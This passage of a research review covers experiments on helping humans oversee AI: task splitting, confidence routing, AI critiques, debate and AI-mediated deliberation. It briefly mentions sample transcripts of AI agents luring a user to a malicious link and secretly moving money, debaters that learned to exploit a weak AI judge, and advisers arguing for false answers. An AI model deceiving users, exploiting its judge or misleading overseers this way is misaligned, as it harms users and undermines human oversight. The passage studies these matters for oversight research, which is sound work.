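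The improvement on long stories is larger, but people contributed very little to it. The model answered 99.5% of the parts itself, and the final score equals its score when working alone. On graduate-level science, it sometimes answered every part with high confidence but made a mistake that it had no way to catch when it combined the answers.

On deception, splitting got every item wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split up the subject of the conversation and left out the question about the AI's behaviour. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payments and answered them all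 itself.

Random yes-or-no guessing would almost never get all 17 out of 17 wrong. The procedure probably often failed to produce a usable answer to the original question, so the result is not evidence that people are bad at spotting deception. Shi and colleagues later had the model state the overall goal first and explain how each part served it. Majority votes on the sabotage transcripts were then right about 72% of the time, compared with 61% without help. That only matched the AI's own score, and with splitting, people still corrected a smaller share of the AI's mistakes across all the tasks (21.8%, down from 36.2%).

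### Why routing found so few of the AI's mistakes

Besides trying to improve people's answers with both forms of help, Xu and colleagues tested whether confidence-based routing could make better use of the answers people gave without help. Across the 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time. Routing raised this to 69.3%, about four more correct answers, while perfect routing would have reached 77.8%.

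The ceiling is low because people could correct the AI on only 85 items, or 8.9%. That share is the product of how often the AI was wrong and how often people were right when it was:

$$0.311 \times 0.287 \approx 0.089$$

People were right on 49.9% of all items but only 28.7% of those the AI got wrong, since many questions were hard for both. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, people could have corrected the AI on about 15.5% of items.

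Routing then sent only 9 of the 85 items to people. The AI's average confidence, after adjustment to match its accuracy on other items, shows why:

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

A low threshold mostly selects questions that people can't answer either. A higher threshold includes more of the 85 useful items, but also items that the AI got right and people got wrong, and there are three times as many of those. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have gained only 0.6 points.

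The problem was worst on deception, where the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Deception tasks made up 19% of the test items but 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. On the hidden-goal transcripts, people detected attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. This suggests routing items to people or the AI by type of threat instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues wrote routing rules based on such patterns and had a language model apply them to new datasets, but this did no better on average than using the AI alone.

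### Help with choosing between two replies

The follow-up also included 800 preference comparisons adapted from AttuneBench. Each showed two chatbot replies, and the reference label was the choice made by the person in the conversation. On the 412 test items, majority votes matched that choice 46.1% of the time without help, 50.2% with suggested answers and 44.7% with splitting. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so neither form of help clearly improved the labels.

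One comparison shows how AI help can mislead raters. A user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Reply A ended by asking whether the effects resembled those in the movie the user had watched, while reply B ended with a general paragraph. The user preferred A, and so did all three raters without help. One assistant, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, called the question about the movie out of place. The other, based on Gemini 3 Flash, treated it as irrelevant or invented. All six raters who had help chose B.

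Neither the raters nor the assistants could see the earlier conversation, where the user may well have mentioned a movie. Shi and colleagues picked this item because the help had such a strong effect, so it isn't typical. But it shows that two assistants from different companies can both lead raters to an answer the user didn't want. If both assistants lack the same context, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

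### Law students checking court files

A study of court work had better results. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling against them without a trial. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

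They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant. Reviewers had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, gave a verdict on each part of a requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the file. Software discarded any quotation it could not find in the file.

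Reviewers with the assistant were right on about 94% of the requirements, compared with 88% for those without it (p = 0.0001), and they took 26% less time. The assistant alone was right on about 93%, and the assisted reviewers' small lead over it was not statistically significant. Assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unassisted reviewers got slightly more of those items right. Assisted reviewers therefore relied on the assistant somewhat too much, but their gains on other items outweighed this.

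The assistant's accuracy explains much of the contrast with Xu and colleagues' results. Their raters had help only on items where the AI was right 38% of the time. The law students reviewed a broad sample of cases with an assistant that was right 93% of the time, so over-reliance could do little damage.

The work was also easier to check. Case files averaged about 55 pages, so finding one date could take a while, but confirming a quotation took one click. Gains were largest on requirements that needed this kind of search. Xu and colleagues' assistant gave reasons for its answers, but checking the reasoning for a logic puzzle may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

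The reviewers' training and tasks also differed. The law students had 80 minutes of training on their task, including practice cases, and applied the same seven requirements to every file. The people in the nine-dataset study had no comparable training and answered questions that ranged from chemistry to humour. Neither study varied training or the type of task separately, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

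Worledge and colleagues also had no group that saw the quotations without the verdict. Showing only the evidence was safer in the fact-checking study, and it might have reduced errors here too. The reference label for each case was the majority decision of three other law students, who each spent about 14 minutes on it. These students may have missed some of the same things as the reviewers.

The benefit may be different in a real court. Students without the assistant rejected too many valid cases. Only 41% of their rejections over the date of last payment were justified, compared with 57% for students who had help. The court tended instead to accept invalid cases. It had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although six had serious defects. Its staff spend about four minutes on a case.

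## Critiques and debates written by AI for human judges

The law students' assistant gave them verdicts on each case. An AI critic instead lists possible faults in an output, and the rater decides which are real. This should help if checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. Debate extends this idea by having two AIs argue for opposing answers and attack each other's arguments in front of a human judge.

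Much of the evidence on how people use AI critics comes from two OpenAI studies published before 2025. Their critics were far weaker than current models, so the studies are better evidence about raters than about what a critic can now find.

### Faults in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is inside a video game.

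The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, either doing their best or deliberately hiding a flaw. For each summary, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by the model. Raters could adopt a critique with one click and edit it, and had no time limit.

Raters with help listed about 50% more faults, and the help barely changed how long they took. Most of their faults came straight from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. That could mean that they were accepting whatever the model offered, so the team asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the results:

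| | No help | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters found more hidden flaws, and the increase was about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of listed faults that were valid hardly fell, but raters listed more faults overall, which implies that false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

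The critiques also lowered raters' scores, from an average of 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 on summaries by the model. There was no reference rating, so we can't tell which average was more accurate. A critic that only looks for faults will tend to push ratings down even when an output is good. Criticizing both outputs in a comparison might partly cancel out this effect, but Saunders and colleagues dropped an early version of the study that used comparisons because it was harder to work with.

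### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code and compared it with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, far longer than most raters in this field get.

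CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did when reviewing programs that other contractors had altered. The test was, if anything, biased against AI critics, because the people planting a bug were supposed to check that a critic missed it at least once in three tries. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, but also to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

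Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, so they were probably easier for people to find.

Contractors then received CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

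| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

Contractors working with CriticGPT removed false alarms but did not find more bugs. The team could make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more problems. Contractors working with it achieved a better balance between false alarms and missed problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

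Another test used real training data, most of it not code. The critic looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported one, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time, which serves as a baseline for disagreement between raters.

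The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down, then unaided raters would also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers (6% ÷ 0.25). In that case, the critiques would have changed nobody's judgment. Some raters may also have believed in problems that the critic invented. Giving the same flagged answers to raters with and without the critique would show how much of the difference came from which answers were flagged and how much from the critiques' influence on raters. Only a reference label could show which group was right.

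McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, because testing this by training models on both sets of labels would have been too expensive. They note that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

### Critiques of critiques

If raters cannot tell whether a critique is right, another critic can examine it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 graduates, most of them full-time raters, on Chinese exam questions. At the first level, people answered the questions directly. At the second, people saw two of those answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third, people also saw two critiques and criticised those.

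| Exam (64 questions each) | Direct answers | Critique of answers | Critique of critiques | Best majority vote for similar total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

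Accuracy rose at every step, although each person spent about as long as before or less. But somebody who criticises two critiques draws on the work of four other people, and a majority vote using a similar amount of work does nearly as well. On average, the chain of critiques beats the best vote by 1.4 points, which is less than one question per exam. Most of the gain therefore comes from pooling more people's work, and the chain itself seems to add much only in mathematics.

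The same raters also judged chains of AI-written critiques on harder questions. In mathematics, they scored 43.8% alone and 68.8% after seeing two answers by the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63.3% itself. They scored 70.3% when they also saw the model's critiques of those answers, but 65.6% when a further level of critiques was added. With a smaller model, accuracy also fell slightly at the last step in both mathematics and English. These drops amount to one to three questions, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign that longer chains keep helping.

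### Two debaters and a judge

A model that criticises its own critiques may repeat the same mistake at every level, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to expose it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method for supervising AI. They argued that debate rewards honesty if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In the main experiments, one debater defends the right answer to a question and the other defends a wrong one. The judge often lacks something the debaters have, such as the story the question is about. This imitates a person supervising an AI that knows more. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy harder for the judge than taking advice from an AI that is usually right.

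Early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers questions about a story, with one argument and supporting quotations for each answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals by hired writers to each argument. Accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

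A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reported a gain from live debates between people, most of whom had experience of competitive debating. Khan and colleagues found one with AI debaters. All four experiments used questions from QuALITY, the dataset of long passages behind the reading task in the RLHF experiment:

| | One argument each | Arguments and rebuttals | Live human debate | AI debate |
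|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 people who also debated | 21 selected raters |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Accuracy with debate | No clear gain | 72.2% | 84% | 88% |
| Compared with | Quotations alone | Quotations alone: 74.8% | One adviser: 74% | One adviser: 78%; no help: 60% |

The judges also differed in how long they worked. The crowd workers who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds once the story appeared. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in more than a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each. But more time alone probably would not have improved the results of the first experiment, since limits of 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in its pilot.

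### What could explain the split

Michael and colleagues suggest that debate worked in their study because the judge could ask questions, the debate could always continue for another round, and the judge could not read the story. Later results cast doubt on the importance of questions and extra rounds. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and AI judges did not become more accurate after the first round or two.

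Access to the story is a more likely explanation. A judge who can search the story doesn't have to rely on the debaters, and may do better by reading it than by reading their arguments. In the fact-checking study, where raters could search the web, the two opposed arguments didn't help either.

The choice of comparison may matter just as much. In both negative experiments, the people without arguments still had the quotations the debaters had picked, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. The later studies compared debate with a single adviser or with no help, so the benefit they measured also included the benefit of the quotations.

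Khan and colleagues tested this split between evidence and argument, though only with AI judges. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when debaters could also argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Letting debaters argue in their own words made the wrong answer easier to defend. Human judges also seem to have relied on the evidence, since 81% of survey respondents said they used mostly quotations. The negative and positive results may therefore agree more than they appear to. Opposed debaters are good at finding the relevant passages, but their arguments may add little or even do harm.

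No experiment has varied access to the text while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains unproven. The human debates also provide weaker evidence than their result suggests. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added the single adviser only in June, so the participants and their amount of practice differed between the two conditions. The ten-point difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

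### One question through a debate

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for the same question under different conditions. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a science fiction story, sold weapons to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the agents as scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

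The debater for the right answer quoted a passage in which the Cubans, arrested with a cache of weapons, claim that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge overlooked the mention of weapons in the first quotation and lowered the probability assigned to the right answer to 30%. The judge also asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

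The first debater pointed out the missed words and quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The opponent offered more of the friendly conversation at the sale. The judge, now at 60%, asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

In the next round, the first debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice he had taken from the Cubans, and another in which an official reports that someone found it there. The judge had asked the opponent for the full passage about the sale, and the opponent supplied the lines in which Pashkov pockets that invoice. The judge went to 99%, noting that the opponent had not contested the evidence of a frame-up.

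On the same question, another judge questioned a single adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Over eleven turns, the adviser repeatedly quoted the sale and mentioned the stolen invoice, but never revealed that Pashkov had planted it or that the Cubans said a Russian had framed them. The judge suspected that the adviser was hiding something, and asked for the beginning and end of the story and for whatever a dishonest debater might use on the other side. The judge still finished at 60% for the wrong answer.

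The difference was that the single adviser could leave out the two facts that settled the question, whereas the debater could not stop an opponent from quoting them. The team chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so they are not typical, but they are consistent with the wider results. Judges did better with human debates than with human advisers, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% compared with 5.8%). In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

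GPT-4 debated the same question less well. Both sides kept repeating the same two quotations, and the judge gave up, calling the discussion circular and assigning a 65% probability to the right answer.

### Following the better speaker

A judge who can't check the story might side with whoever argues better. Training debaters to win would then produce skilled persuaders, as training models for raters' approval did in the RLHF experiments. Supporters of debate reply that a false claim gives the opponent something to attack, so skill should help the honest side more.

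The best support for debate comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive arguments helped AI judges only when two debaters opposed each other. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. But both debaters in these tests were copies of the same model, and a judge might still be misled when the better debater argues for the wrong answer.

The ratings that they gave their debaters allow a rough estimate of this risk. Write $T$ for the rating advantage that comes from defending the right answer, and $s$ for the lead in general skill of the debater with the wrong one. The chance that the judge is right is

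$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(T-s)/400}}$$

If human judges are right 88% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, $T$, the rating advantage from arguing for the right answer, is about 346 points. The GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 201 points above the GPT-3.5 debater. If GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer and GPT-4-Turbo for the wrong one, the formula predicts that judges would be right about 70% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the ratings came from AI judges and humans seem to find different things persuasive. It suggests that having the right answer helps a debater a lot, but a stronger opponent could remove much of that advantage. Using the same model for both debaters avoids the most obvious inequality.

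The reasons for human judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In the human debates, Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of wrong verdicts. In 46%, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A verdict could have more than one cause. For AI debates, Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of wrong verdicts to poor use of evidence by the debater with the right answer. Better debaters could fix that problem, although a better opponent might also mislead judges more effectively.

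A false argument can also succeed by being too complicated to refute. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems in which the dishonest side gave long arguments with many steps. The honest side knew the conclusion was wrong but could not show which step had failed. This seldom works in debates about short stories, because a single quotation can expose a lie. It might work more often in debates about advanced science.

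Judges can also be too sure of what they have learned. In the human study, they stated a probability $p$ for the right answer and lost a small amount for each of $t$ extra rounds:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

A judge who stops immediately with 50% confidence in each answer scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges who heard one human adviser averaged −1.24, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this low score, and confident mistakes lower a score far more. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1% loses 6.6 points.

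### Debates on contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had opinions about the subject, unlike the judges of the QuALITY debates, who had none about the stories. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after hearing from GPT-4o, they judged whether specific claims were true. The reference labels came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific articles. A session took about 11 minutes, and the AI could cite sources.

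The published figures allow us to work out which way people's labels moved:

| Share of 448 sessions | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 9.6% | 19.0% |
| All changes | 26.1% | 36.6% |

The single adviser changed more labels than the debate did but did not make them more accurate. Both corrected people's mistakes about equally often, but debate did better because it led people away from a right answer half as often.

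A single adviser moved people's accuracy almost equally far in either direction. Accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser defended the truth and fell from about 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. Still, when the adviser opposed people's first answer, those who had been wrong changed their minds more often (75%) than those who had been right (51%).

These figures also show when a developer might prefer one adviser. If it is right on a share $a$ of claims and people respond as they did here, their accuracy is

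$$0.84a + 0.37(1-a)$$

which passes the 70% achieved with debate once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. People might trust a more reliable adviser more, which would change both numbers. But debate is clearly most useful where nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or where it may have a reason to mislead.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical participants. The single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Among sceptics, the final difference between debate and the adviser was not significant (p = 0.2).

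People were overconfident both after a debate and after hearing one adviser. The mean squared error of their final probabilities was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The second error is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

### Stronger debaters, less evidence

The most recent large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. In several experiments, 507 people each judged one claim about a little-known scientific or technical development. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

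Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who heard a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. The debate group improved more, but it happened to start below chance, and people who start at 41% and then merely guess will also improve, to 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

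Two other groups read a debate about the claim before discussing it. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than guessing, so debate probably helped. But it is far below the 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues, even though these debaters were much stronger.

The lack of trustworthy quotations may be part of the reason. Khan and colleagues warned that their method depended on quotations the judge could trust, because otherwise a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true. The newer debates had no quotation tool, and each turn was limited to 100 words. A judge who knew nothing about supersonic aircraft had to choose between two fluent accounts. The topics and judges also differed between the studies, so a direct test would have to give the same debaters verified sources on some claims and not on others.

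Confident judges were more accurate. Among people who judged alone or later discussed the claim with other people, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those at least 75% confident. A developer could keep only confident labels, as in confidence-based routing, but this would discard many labels.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also describe recent attempts to train models through debate. In one, training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited the training score less than models trained with a standard method that used AI feedback.

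Combining people's separate verdicts worked better than group discussion. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among people who had read a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In another condition, two to four people discussed the claim with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate. Their individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion.

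## Judgments of value after reflection, discussion and repetition

Most of the questions in the debate experiments had right answers, so researchers could check whether people who changed their minds had become more accurate. They can't do this for labels about how harmful a request is or whether a policy is fair, but they can test whether people's labels change when they think longer, talk to others or answer the same question again.

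### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (first circulated as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have no opinion to report and make one up on the spot. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers.

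The team looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). PluriHarms raters judged requests, not replies, so their ratings are not preference labels in the usual sense.

The first test compared scores that one person gave to very similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. But only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained the same reply, and 44 of those also came from the same model. People who give different scores to different replies are not contradicting themselves. The paper does not report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so the 44 cases show that large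 swings happen but not how often.

Some scores changed drastically. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference. They classified another 32% as constructed preferences, which people put together from whatever comes to mind. The rest were four apparent mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and one real but unsettled view.

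The coding rules partly determined these results. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about something like a greeting, so they counted inconsistent scores on greetings as non-attitudes. A bored or careless rater could have produced the same scores.

PluriHarms compared each rater's scores on three pairs of differently worded requests that it treated as equivalent, because nobody rated the same request twice. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other version.

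However, raters may not have considered the two versions equivalent. The reactor requests had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, while the averages in the other two pairs were within about one point of each other. Random indecision would leave the averages roughly equal, so many raters probably saw the first reactor request as more dangerous.

### What removing inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency. The team grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

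$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the rater scored everything in the theme about the same. A ratio of 1 means the scores varied as much as a random selection of the rater's other scores.

But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write versions of requests at 11 levels, from fully benign to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. Rater A scores them all 90, so A's ratio is 0. Rater B scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If B's scores for other requests vary as widely, B's ratio is 1, the same as for someone answering at random, even if B would give identical scores next week.

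Raters who treat everything in a topic as equally harmful therefore score better on this measure. This may help explain why raters with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65).

The paper's appendix also suggests that filtering had a smaller effect than the main text reports. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by half that, 6.6 points.

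To test majority labels, the team repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority than panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). Together these make 28 requests (18.7%), so the reported 18.6% seems to combine the results of two opposite filters that no developer would use together.

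Even the 11% has no baseline showing how many labels would flip by chance. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, with 64% meant to come from the middle three of the 11 levels. If 60% of people would score a request above 50, two random panels of five will reach different majorities about 43% of the time. Drawing many panels averages out much of this noise, but the team would also need to remove a random half of the raters to measure the baseline.

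### Unstable raters or different views

The filter mostly removes permissive raters, who see less harm in the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these raters' judgments as less stable and argue that such judgments should not automatically count as much as others. But permissive raters may simply believe that fewer requests are harmful, in which case the filter removes a real point of view.

Some evidence supports this second reading. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. But AI models predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters. That improvement would be hard to achieve if people answered at random, although some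 of it may come from habits such as favouring the high end of the scale.

However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so the filter doesn't remove any obvious social group more than others. It could still remove some opinions more than others, because people with similar backgrounds can disagree, as the computer science graduates did about comments in code.

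A better test would be to have everyone rate the same requests again a week later. If the permissive raters changed their scores more than others did, their labels would be less stable. Otherwise, the filter would be removing people for their opinions.

Removing annotators for their opinions is reasonable if their job is to apply a company's rules. But if they represent the public, Coyne argues that developers must select them randomly or representatively, and filtering out permissive annotators afterward would undermine that selection.

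Developers can check raters' consistency fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to identify very erratic raters, but not to rank the others precisely. A rater who matches their earlier labels 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats.

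Asking raters the same question again also can't reveal that they interpret it differently from one another. If one rater thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means emotionally supportive, both can give consistent answers, and neither needs to be wrong about what they value.

### Group discussion through an AI mediator

Repeating a question shows whether a view is stable, but not whether discussion would change it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran the largest experiments on the effect of discussion in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

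Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part. In the main ones, groups of about five discussed three political questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other directly. For each question, the procedure was:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. One language model wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election used these predictions to choose which statements to show.
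3. The members ranked the statements they saw and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements, which the members ranked again.

Participants rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The team measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100.

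The three main experiments had 1,692 participants in total, and agreement rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. If nobody is neutral, a rise of eight points equals one person joining the majority in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement in their groups didn't change. The team recruited them separately, so they may have differed from the other participants, but the result suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to increase agreement. In an exploratory analysis, views also moved closer together when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come more from the mediated process than from AI.

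Agreement can rise because people give in to the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. The AI's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, more than the minorities' average 29% share of these groups, so the AI did not simply write what the majority wanted.

That weight partly reflects how the developers designed the system. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that a different rule for combining the predicted rankings could give minorities more influence. We don't know whether the same people would have reached different views under that rule.

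### Whether separate groups moved the same way

If discussion leads people toward an answer they would all accept on reflection, separate groups should move in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues could test this because they also recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population and had every group discuss the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. They found some evidence of a shared direction on five of them:

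| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The first two shifts are well supported ($p < 0.001$), but the evidence for the others is weaker, and the team looked for shifts on all nine questions without predicting which would appear. Views on Brexit did not change.

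All the groups used the same AI mediator, which may have pushed them in the same direction. The team found no significant link between how far the statements leaned toward a position and how many people moved toward it ($p = 0.15$), but the test was too small to rule one out. People became more favourable to both asylum seekers and national pride, which makes a simple political bias less likely.

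Participants heard no expert testimony and did no research, so their views changed mainly because of other people's opinions and the AI's summaries. They also rated their positions immediately after working on a shared statement. Some may have reported more agreement than they felt, and without a later survey we can't tell how long the change lasted.

### A shift in values that soon faded

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's values again after an AI conversation, but only within the same session. Their 200 US participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time. In one, a man had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a questionnaire about their own values.

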